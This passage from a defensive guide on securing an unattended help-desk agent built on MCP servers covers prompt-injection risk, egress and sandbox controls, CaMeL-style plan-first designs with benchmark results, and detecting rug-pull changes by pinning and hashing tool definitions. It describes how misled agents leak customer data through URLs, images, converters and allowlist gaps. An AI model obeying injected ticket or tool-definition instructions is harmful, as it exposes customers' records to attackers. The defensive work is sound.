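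The two claims conflict less than they appear to. Training has made successful attacks much rarer, so the structural argument is wrong if it means that models cannot improve. But no published test justifies treating the attacks' success rate as zero, and the companies that train the models don't claim that it is zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic still calls it an active area of research.

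On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. That reduction makes Opus 5 the better choice for the nightly agent, and switching may require only a change of settings. It would still be unsafe to let the agent issue unlimited refunds, because one ticket with a successful attack could cost the company more than it had saved when the other attacks failed.

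## Limiting the damage a misled agent can do

If a malicious ticket gets the nightly agent to follow an attacker's instructions, the damage depends on which data the agent can read, what its tools can change and where it can send text. The administrator can limit all three before the run starts, without having to predict what the ticket will contain.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out

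An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send information to the outside world. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination. GitHub's server supplied all three by itself in the case that exposed a salary. Users can also create the combination by connecting several servers that are each reasonable alone, and Willison points out that vendors can't protect users who do this.

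An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

Some ways for data to leave are easy to overlook. Any tool that requests a web page can send data out in the page's address. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images hosted on outside websites, so opening an email could send private data to an attacker's site.

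Closing the outward channel does not prevent deletion. A misled agent that can delete tickets can do so without ever contacting the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the last condition. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
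- it can change something or communicate externally

The nightly agent has all three. The rule is useful because the administrator can apply it to a list of tools before the agent runs. But an agent that follows the rule can still mislead its user. If the agent could only read tickets and report to Maria, a malicious ticket might still make it leave out a serious complaint.

### Isolating local servers

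A local server has all the user's access unless a container or an operating-system sandbox restricts it to certain folders, network addresses and system functions. The operating system then blocks everything else. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting local servers with minimal privileges and letting users explicitly grant more access, for example to one folder. The NSA recommends isolating each tool separately, using AppContainers on Windows or seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux.

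A restriction built into one tool is weaker than an operating-system rule because the agent may have another tool that does the same thing. Google's programming environment Antigravity refused to open files that a project had excluded from its shared code. Such files often contain passwords. In November 2025, PromptArmor showed that a misled agent could still read one with a general command tool, which the restriction did not cover. An operating-system rule against reading the file would have applied to both tools. Willison recommends giving programming agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a leak costs little.

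Sandboxing the help-desk server would stop malicious code in it from reading the rest of the disk. It would also limit the damage from ordinary bugs, which can permanently destroy files. But the server still needs access to the tickets, so a misled agent can use it to close the wrong ones. A sandbox also doesn't protect against a poisoned tool definition or a remote server.

Neither the Model Context Protocol project nor the NSA gives figures for how many tasks fail because of sandboxing. Failures are probably rare for a server that always uses the same few files and addresses, once somebody has identified the ones it needs. They are likely to be more common for a programming agent that installs new software on every job.

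### Restricting outgoing connections

A firewall or proxy can block every outgoing connection except those to approved addresses. This works even if the model is completely misled, because no model takes part in the decision. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, applies the same idea by limiting the network requests that could carry data out. OpenAI says the mode does not keep injected instructions out of the content ChatGPT reads, and that these instructions can still make its answers wrong.

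Several products that restricted connections still had a way out. Willison describes these cases:

| Product | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | the approved list included Anthropic's own service, which could accept uploads to an attacker's account | none described |
| Antigravity | the default list included a site that records requests for whoever set up the page | Google listed data theft as a known issue it was working on |
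| Salesforce Agentforce | the list included an expired domain, which researchers then registered | Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the agent's links |
| Claude's web-fetch tool | the tool could follow links in pages it had fetched, so its choice of links could reveal data | Anthropic removed that ability |

Allowing a whole domain is risky if strangers can have accounts there. That is a good reason to follow the NSA's advice and permit only specific addresses and methods of access. The company's proxy could also attach the company's credential to each request and reject requests that carry any other credential, which would block uploads to an attacker's account on an approved service.

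Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, says that Lockdown Mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk, but does not say how many tasks it prevents. Such limits would greatly restrict an agent that researches unfamiliar websites but barely affect the nightly agent, which needs the same few addresses every night.

### Separating servers by data sensitivity

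The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public data, such as weather, go in one group, and tools for health or financial records go in another with controlled access. For private data, it prefers a tool server that the company runs locally.

The groups have to be in separate runs, because most hosts put the definitions from every connected server into one context. If the currency converter is connected only to a run that never loads the customer-records server, its definition cannot influence how the agent uses those records. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing MCP defences by where they operate and finds that most protect individual tools, with gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain. Separating runs is the host's job, so given those gaps, a company may have to set it up itself.

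The drawback is that no single run can do a job that needs both groups. To convert a refund, the company could fetch the exchange rate in a separate run and pass it to the main run. The host should accept only a number within a plausible range, because passing on the converter's whole answer would also pass on any instructions in it.

### Gateways that check each call

A gateway is a program that relays an agent's calls to the tool servers. It can apply one set of rules to every agent in the company and keep those rules out of the model's reach. Credentials alone aren't enough because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

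Until this year, a gateway had to read the body of each MCP message to learn which tool the agent was calling. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to copy the method and the tool name into HTTP headers, which ordinary network equipment can read. A server can also mark certain arguments for copying. A call to the chat server might look like this, with identifiers left out:

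```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: post_message
Mcp-Param-Channel: support-team
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "post_message",
    "arguments": {
      "channel": "support-team",
      "text": "14 new tickets, 3 about late deliveries"
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway can allow `post_message` for this channel and refuse everything else. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the copied arguments the underrated part of the change. A gateway can use them only if the server's developer has marked the right arguments for copying, so it may still need to read the request body to check the channel.

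The specification requires servers to compare each call's header with its body and reject any mismatch. Otherwise, a call with `read_tickets` in its header and `delete_ticket` in its body would get through a gateway that reads only the header, and a server that reads only the body would delete the ticket. A misled model can't easily cause a mismatch, because the client fills in the header from the body, but a faulty or malicious client can.

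Servers using older protocol versions may not make this comparison, so the specification advises gateways that enforce rules from these headers to refuse calls that use an older version or don't state one. If the company doesn't trust the server to make the comparison, the gateway should read the body itself. Clients also encode names that contain unusual characters, so a gateway that blocks certain names must decode them first. An allowlist is safer because the gateway refuses any encoded name it doesn't recognise.

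Headers also create a privacy problem because many systems log them. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a warning from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, that copying sensitive values into headers exposes them. A server's developer should not mark an argument for copying into a header if it contains a customer's address. Local servers that communicate over stdio have no HTTP headers, so a network gateway cannot inspect those calls.

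Some gateways also scan tool results for injected instructions. These filters can reject a lot of harmless text. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro but reduced its completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. The number of tasks lost varies widely between products. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

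Defences that do well on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports. The NSA also warns that proxies that inspect MCP traffic are still immature, particularly for sensitive data. For the nightly agent, a gateway that allows only a short list of tools and channels is sounder than one that tries to recognise malicious text.

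### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

An ordinary agent decides what to do next after each tool result, so any result can change its course. A plan-first design avoids this by choosing the steps before the agent has read anything from outside. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. It builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, of dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

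1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. It never sees the tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool result as a variable.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer as another variable.
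4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the company's rules.

A program for the nightly summary might look like this:

```python
tickets = read_tickets(day="yesterday")
records = [get_customer(t.account_id) for t in tickets]
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the problems", tickets, records)
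post_message(channel="support-team", text=summary)
```

A malicious ticket can change the text of `summary`, but it can't add a step that deletes tickets or posts to a different channel, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the ticket.

The attacker may still be able to change the values that the program uses. If `account_id` came from the ticket's text, a customer could enter somebody else's number and get that person's record into the summary. To prevent this, a rule could check the labels and allow only lookups that use the account number the help desk stores with the ticket.

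Attackers can also influence choices that the program leaves open. If the program alerts an engineer whenever a ticket is urgent, a customer can write a ticket that seems urgent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it.

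For MCP, the most important gap is that CaMeL treats tool definitions as trusted, and the privileged model has to read them to write the program. A poisoned definition from the currency converter could therefore corrupt the program. The administrator would still have to keep untrusted servers out of the run, or write the definitions for the privileged model by hand.

CaMeL checks its rules while the program runs, so it may detect a forbidden step after the agent has closed several tickets. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and tests each path against rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can reject some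 safe programs, but for an unattended run, a rejected plan is usually better than a half-finished job.

### Untrusted text that passes between agents

A company might give ticket reading to one agent and messaging to another, and protect each with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues show why this can fail. In their experiment, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. The notification agent sent the Slack message but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

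The database agent and the main agent both followed their original plans. But the main agent put its summary, which included the injected instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and wrote it into the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately. The request might be "send the attached text to the attached recipient". The text and the recipient are stored as variables that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. The interpreter rejects any request that contains text from a tool result.

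They tested this on a version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with the tools divided among several agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of this improvement came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, so it is hard to tell from these fixed attacks how much CaMeL would help a company that uses a recent model.

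### The cost in completed tasks

Plan-first agents complete fewer tasks, mainly because they can't change their plans when they learn something new. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by about one more point for the two strongest.

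Some failures were hard to notice. When an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the main agent's program continued without checking. The nightly agent could likewise summarise Tuesday's tickets when Wednesday's weren't available. The program should therefore check that the tickets' dates match the date it asked for.

Published results for CaMeL on AgentDojo vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent, which also restrict tool calls but let the agent choose its steps as it goes, each completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks.

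The set-up probably explains part of this variation. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program to process tool results it has never seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. AgentDojo's tools lack such descriptions, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add them. A company would have to add them to its own tools too, but only once per tool.

AgentDojo also flatters plan-first designs, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require it. Each also includes a helpful instruction in outside text, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. These are the ranges for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5:

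| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| PIGuard | filters tool results | 10–12% | 1–2% |
| Progent | updates the permitted tools during the task | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | makes a plan, then checks each departure from it | 30–37% | 1–3% |
| CaMeL | follows a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's 0% attack rate means little here because its agent completed no tasks and so had few opportunities to do harm. Progent did badly because it often set the wrong permissions when many tools were available, and over a long task these mistakes blocked most of the tools the agent needed. An administrator who writes permissions for three familiar servers is less likely to have this problem.

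The models in the table are old, but Li and colleagues report that the defences still performed poorly with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also chose tasks that are difficult for fixed plans. The results are a good reason not to use CaMeL for open-ended research or shopping, but they don't apply to a job that has the same steps every night.

Protecting an agent also usually takes more computation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences need computation beyond the agent's own. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL design uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while Fides, another design that tracks where data came from, uses 29.6 times as many. Fides uses more because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every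 step.

Systems that check calls without fixing a plan keep more of an agent's usefulness, but some attacks still succeed. When attackers optimised their text against Kairos, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. That 8.8% is too high for a company to rely on such a check alone if one successful attack could expose a customer's records.

### Finding the dangerous path in the nightly agent

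Before choosing a design, the administrator can list what each tool gives to a misled agent. Suppose the agent has the ticket and refund permissions from the approval rules, as well as the currency converter:

| Tool | Private data it returns | Text from strangers | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_tickets` | customers' complaints | yes | nothing |
| `get_customer` | addresses and orders | some fields that customers fill in | nothing |
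| `close_ticket` | none | no | closes up to 30 duplicates a night |
| `prepare_refund` | none | no | leaves a refund for a person to approve |
| `convert_currency` | none | from the converter's operator | sends its arguments to the operator |
| `post_message` | none | no | posts to the support team's channel |

A malicious ticket contains instructions to look up other customers, and `get_customer` returns their addresses. To leak the addresses, the agent then needs a way to send them outside the company.

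One way the agent can send out an address is through the converter. If any of the converter's arguments accepts free text, the agent can put the address there, and the converter's operator will receive it. This helps only an attacker who runs the converter or can read its logs, and such an attacker could have put the instruction in the converter's definition instead of in a ticket.

Data could also leak through the chat channel, although only employees can read it. If the chat application automatically loads images or previews links, a message can make it send an outside website a request containing a customer's address, as in the Copilot Cowork case. An employee clicking a link could have the same effect. An allowlist that checks only the channel name would permit the message.

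Deletion is less of a danger here because the agent has no tool for deleting tickets, and the help-desk server closes a ticket only after confirming that another ticket has the same customer and order. A token that permits only the agent's current actions would prevent it from deleting tickets even if someone later added a deletion tool to the server.

### Two ways to redesign it

The simpler redesign blocks the routes through which the agent could send data out and otherwise leaves the agent unchanged. The administrator disconnects the converter and has the host fetch exchange rates separately. The host removes links and images from the agent's message before posting it, then adds its own ticket links, built from the ticket numbers. The administrator also turns off automatic previews in the channel. A proxy blocks every address except those of the help desk, the customer-records server,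 the chat service and the model's provider.

A stricter redesign replaces most of the agent with a fixed program. For each ticket, a model without tools chooses one of 12 categories and an urgency from 1 to 3. The model reads each ticket separately, so one ticket cannot affect how it classifies another. Ordinary code rejects any answer outside these options. The code also looks up the customer by the account number stored in the help desk, closes duplicates by the existing rule, prepares refunds by a fixed formula, and posts a table of results.

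| | Close the ways out | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Could customer data reach an outsider? | only through a route that the administrator has missed | only through a fault in the code, because the model never sees the records |
| Could the summary include the wrong customer's record? | yes, but only employees would see it | no, unless the help desk stored the wrong account number |
| Could a malicious ticket hide other complaints? | yes | no, it can only get itself classified wrongly |
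| Could it affect refunds? | yes, but a person must approve each one | only by changing its own category, and a person must still approve |
| What work is lost? | currency conversion by the agent, and its own links and images | a written summary, patterns nobody anticipated, and follow-up on unusual tickets |
| What does it take to build? | mostly changes to settings | some programming and a tested list of categories |

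The administrator should make the simpler changes immediately, since they take little work and remove the routes for theft that the inventory revealed. The written summary could still deceive employees, for example by giving an attacker's phone number as the customer's. Maria's team should treat any request in the summary as something a customer may have written.

The fixed program is worth building if the team mainly uses the summary to see how many customers reported late deliveries and which tickets are urgent. A table is enough for that, and the program removes several risks with little downside. But if the team mainly needs the summary to spot new problems that fit none of the 12 categories, the program would leave out what they most need to know. The administrator can test this by running both versions on a month of old tickets and asking the team what the table missed.

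The choice matters more if the company later wants to answer customers at night. In the simpler design, sending replies would again create a way for data to leak. The fixed program could safely send a standard reply containing only details from the recipient's own record.

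## Detecting changes after a server is approved

The administrator has checked the help-desk server, read its tool definitions and written the agent's rules around them. Those checks and rules are based on the server as it was in early December. The agent will still be calling it every night in March, and by then the server may be different even if nobody at the company has changed anything.

### How an approval goes out of date

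The npm package can change whenever the configuration accepts newer versions of the package or its libraries, and the operator of the remote server can replace the code behind `https://mcp.example.com` at any time. Either update can introduce new tool definitions, which the Model Context Protocol specification allows. The publisher can also issue a new registry record with a different address, so a client that looks up the server again connects to another machine.

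A silent change alters a server's text or location but leaves its name and identifiers the same. A rug pull is worse, because the server behaves well until someone approves it and then turns harmful. According to Shen and colleagues, rug pulls include rewritten descriptions, redirected addresses, backdoors in new code, compromised dependencies, and gradual drift in which no single step looks alarming. The attacker may be the original developer, as with `postmark-mcp`, or somebody who has taken over the developer's account.

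Ordinary maintenance can look identical to an attack. A vendor that switches cloud providers moves its server to a new host, and a thief with the vendor's publishing credential could make the same change. Both would pass the registry's name check. An administrator who compares the two versions can see what changed, but can't tell from the comparison why it changed.

A non-malicious update can also undermine a company's rules. Desktop Commander is a tool server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which chooses the program that interprets the command. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *SchemaCaps* that every old call still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what the agent could run.

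### Hosts rarely ask again

Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients, libraries and scanners in September 2026. They tested four with a server that added an argument to a tool partway through a session, and relied on source code or documentation for the rest. Six did not ask for new approval when a tool changed. Visual Studio Code identifies a tool by its name, so an old approval also covers the changed tool. They could not determine how the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, behave because their code is closed and their documentation does not cover the case.

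Under the protocol, a server should notify subscribed clients when its tools change, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that clients are not required to seek consent again. The NSA warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data after approval without triggering any review. Browsers have dealt with a similar problem by disabling an extension when an update adds a permission.

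An administrator who relies on a scanner should check what it compares. For example, mcp-scan used to record a hash of each tool's description, so it gave no warning when only the arguments changed. Version 0.4.6 removed that check.

### How often registry entries change

The census in *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive registry records for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote addresses at least once.

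| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The census classifies 40.6% of the servers as having changed silently, but it counts any edit to a server's registry description, which has at most 100 characters, so even correcting a spelling mistake qualifies. The 370 servers that moved to another host deserve more attention, because the host receives the agent's calls. The census classifies most of these moves as routine migrations and does not identify any as an attack.

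When a server moves, only clients that get its address from the registry will follow the new record. If the company's configuration contains the address, the agent keeps using the old one. That is also dangerous, because the vendor may eventually give up the old domain and a stranger could register it.

### Why the odds ratio does not show cause

Among the 6,699 multi-version servers whose code the census could scan, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. For example, if 10% of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, about 25% of those with silent changes would have one.

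This does not mean that changing a description makes a server less secure. The comparison does not adjust for code size or project age, both of which were associated with more findings elsewhere in the census. A project with more releases has also had more chances to change its entry. The census suggests that careless working habits lead developers both to rewrite their entries often and to leave flaws in their code.

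An administrator can still use the ratio as a reason to look more closely at a server whose entry keeps changing, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular change is a rug pull.

### Why a daily rate is misleading

Gautam Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* followed the official registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies. Between copies, the median share of entries that changed was 1.465% a day. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, independently of the past, the share that changed within 30 days would be:

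1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

Bharti then checked the entries directly and found that only 11.9% had changed within 30 days. Across three separate 30-day periods, the figure ranged from 11.4% to 12.3%.

| Period | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The 89-day measurement is the weakest because it could include only servers that were in the registry near the start, when the registry was much smaller.

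The prediction fails because the same servers change repeatedly. Suppose one server in a registry of 100 changes every day and the others never change. The daily rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but the real number is one. In Bharti's data, 4,652 servers produced all 15,805 changes, an average of 3.4 each. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed.

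### Reconciling 51.1% with 11.9%

The census's figure counts any change since a server joined the registry, up to eleven months earlier, but only among servers with at least two versions. Bharti's figure counts changes over 30 days among all servers present at the start of that period, including those that never published a second version.

The two results are much closer when the census's figure covers the whole registry. Published records are immutable, so a server with only one version cannot have changed its entry:

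4,547 / 21,643 ≈ 21.0%

Bharti found that about 25% of servers changed at least once in 89 days. Bharti's hash covers the whole record, so a new version number alone probably counts as a change, whereas the census compared only descriptions, packages and addresses.

Both studies also found that many changes come early. In the census, the median server that changed did so on the day it was first published. Bharti followed one group of new servers and found that changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Publishers presumably correct their entries soon after seeing them online. A server listed for several months is therefore likely to need fewer reviews, though an attacker could wait that long.

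### The text that neither study sees

The registry does not store tool definitions, so neither study could observe changes to the text that the model reads. A server's operator could add a hostile instruction to a tool definition without changing the registry entry, and Bharti would still count the server among the three-quarters that were unchanged. Until registries record definitions, as *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) proposes, the only way to find such a change is to run the server or connect to it.

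Smaller studies have done this for published packages. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers for *MCPEvol-Bench*. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. Rewritten tool descriptions and added tools were among the most common changes. These figures cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate, but they show that tool definitions often change during normal development.

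Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 servers and recorded the tool definitions each release sent. They found 580 cases in which a tool's arguments changed but every old call still worked. In 412 of these, the tool accepted something it had not accepted before. The researchers judged that at least 76 changes affected an argument that controls what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, and the sample was official and heavily downloaded packages, so the counts can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole registry.

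### Pinning the version and the host

Pinning means recording exactly what someone approved and refusing or flagging anything else. For the npm package, the administrator should record the exact version and a hash, and use a lock file to fix the version of every library the package installs.

Checking a server's version number is not enough to detect changes in its behavior. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks. Three tools responded differently after being reinstalled at the same version. The development kit they used accepted a wide range of versions of another library, and the reinstallation brought in a newer one that worded its error messages differently. The change was harmless, but a compromised library could have been installed the same way.

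The administrator cannot pin the code of a remote server, but the host can pin the server's address and refuse to follow a redirect or a new registry record to a different one. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends identifying a registry record by its server name and version, because several records can share an address. The company's inventory should therefore list the name, version and address. Publishers can issue a new record just to correct the entry, so a new record does not always mean new software.

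### Hashing the tool definitions

A pinned local package normally sends the same tool definitions until the company updates it. A remote server's definitions can change overnight, so this is where hashing is most useful. The host can compute a hash, or fingerprint, for each tool like this:

```python
import hashlib
import json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
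```

Sorting the fields prevents a false alarm when a server sends the same definition with its fields in a different order. The host stores the approved fingerprints by server and tool name and compares them with new ones whenever it gets the tool list.

The code above covers the whole definition, but some software covers less. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, has an optional check that covers a tool's title, description and arguments, according to code published by Socket. It would miss a change in a tool's annotation from destructive to read-only, which matters if the host uses annotations to decide when to ask for approval. FastMCP, a framework for building tool servers, does not define one standard fingerprint because the fields that matter vary by application, according to its documentation. For an unattended agent, the safest fingerprint includes everything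 the model or the host reads. If the server delivers skills, the host should pin their checksums too.

The host should make the comparison, using the list it is about to give the model. A separate checking program may receive a different list because it uses different credentials, or its copy may be out of date. Bharti ran a scanner that judged registry descriptions and found that 747 of its 18,543 verdicts applied to text no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had read an old copy of the registry.

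Bharti's first count was 781, but 34 of those were false alarms because one program had removed spaces at the ends of the text before hashing it and another had not. The host should use the same code to make the approved fingerprint and to check it.

### When to compare

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires a server to state how long a client may treat its tool list as fresh, but the server can still change its tools before that period ends. The model continues to read approved text while the host uses its stored copy. The risk comes when the host fetches a new copy, so the host should compare the new fingerprints with the approved ones before any new text enters the model's context.

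A server can change its tool definitions in the middle of a run. The `productivity-suite` server changed its definitions after three tool calls, so a host that compared them only at 2 a.m. could have missed the change. Comparing them again at every refresh would have caught it.

A long tool list may arrive in several pages, and the specification does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other if the tools change while the client is fetching the list. If a tool seems to be missing or duplicated, the host should fetch the whole list again before raising an alarm.

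Developers can also avoid giving the model new definitions automatically. Vercel offers a program that copies a server's definitions into the developer's own code, where they stay fixed. Later changes to the server's descriptions then don't affect the model. But a call may fail if the server stops accepting the old arguments, and the server's operator can still change what the tool does.

### Which changes should stop a run

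The strictest rule requires new approval after any change to a tool definition. Ameur and colleagues counted how many requests different rules would have produced for the tools in their sample:

| Rule | When it requires approval | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | any change | 2,004 |
| Pin the arguments | any change to the arguments | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | the tool might accept something it did not accept before | 645 |
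| Compatibility | an old call might no longer work | 617 |

All four rules would also have required approval for 907 new tools. The compatibility rule suits software developers but is a poor security check, because it would have accepted all 412 changes that widened what a tool could do. SchemaCaps is designed to stop those changes with only slightly more approval requests.

SchemaCaps ignores changes to descriptions. Of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule, 807 concerned only a tool's wording, which is where hostile instructions are most likely to appear. An unattended agent that reads strangers' tickets and customer records should therefore use the strictest rule. This takes less work than reviewing 2,004 separate changes, because the requests came from at most 565 updates. For example, one server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a person could review those changes together.

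Even a change made without malicious intent can cause an unattended agent to fail. Liu and colleagues had a language model modify 123 servers in ways that real developers do, then gave agents the same tasks as before. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, a tool for finding train tickets had new optional parameters for minimum and maximum price. The agent set both to zero and found no trains. A help-desk agent could similarly misuse a new filter and wrongly report that there were no support tickets.

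For the nightly agent, the host could respond like this:

| Change | Response at night |
|---|---|
| New registry version, but the pinned package and address are the same | continue and record it |
| New tool on an approved server | keep its definition away from the model and continue |
| Changed definition of a tool that the summary doesn't need, such as `close_ticket` | withhold that tool and continue |
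| Changed definition of `read_tickets`, or the tool is missing | end the run and alert the team |
| Different remote host | send no credentials and end the run |
| Package or library differs from the pinned one | do not start the server |

To withhold a tool, the host has to remove its definition from the context and refuse calls to it. If the model has already read a changed definition, the host should end the run and start a new one after review. The summary should list the steps the agent skipped, so that the team doesn't mistake a partial run for a complete one with little to report.

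### Approving the new version

A fingerprint shows only that a tool definition changed, so the host should also save the full text. In the morning, the administrator can compare the old and new definitions side by side. The comparison should reveal invisible characters, because an attacker can use them to write instructions that a model can read but a person can't see.

Programmers can handle changes to tool definitions in their normal code review. One project documented by DataStax, a database company, keeps the approved definitions in a lock file. If a definition changes unexpectedly, an automatic check fails and somebody investigates. If the developers made the change on purpose, they update the lock file, and the reviewer sees which tools are different. The agent and its servers must not be able to edit that file.

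How much the administrator needs to recheck depends on what changed. If a sentence in a description was only reworded for clarity, a careful reading may be enough. A new package version needs the same trial with invented tickets as the first one. If a server has moved, the administrator should confirm the new address with the vendor through a contact the company already had, because an attacker may also control the contact details in the new record.

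### How much work this takes

Bharti measured 2.04 description changes per 1,000 registry entries a day. A company with 200 typical servers could therefore expect about 12 a month:

200 × 2.04 / 1,000 × 30 ≈ 12

If each review took a hypothetical 20 minutes, the reviews would take about four hours in total. At the same rate of change, the nightly agent's three servers would produce about two changes a year.

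These estimates could be too high or too low. By their tenth week, the new servers in Bharti's study had only 0.7 description changes per 1,000 server-days, which would be about four a month for 200 servers. But tool definitions contain far more text than a registry description and probably change more often. The company can get a better estimate by recording fingerprints for a month before letting changes stop any runs.

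Hash comparisons should cover every server, not just those that have changed before. Bharti tested a policy of rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes. The policy caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% when newly listed servers were included. It missed most of them because few servers had changed their descriptions before. Computing a hash takes almost no time, and a person is needed only when a hash has changed.

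### What hashing cannot catch

A hash check accepts any tool definition the administrator approved, even if it contains a hostile instruction that nobody noticed. The check does not cover tool results, so it misses a malicious ticket returned by a tool. It also cannot detect new behaviour behind an unchanged definition, so `postmark-mcp` could start copying emails without changing any tool's description or arguments. Pinning its last harmless version would have helped only until somebody approved the update.

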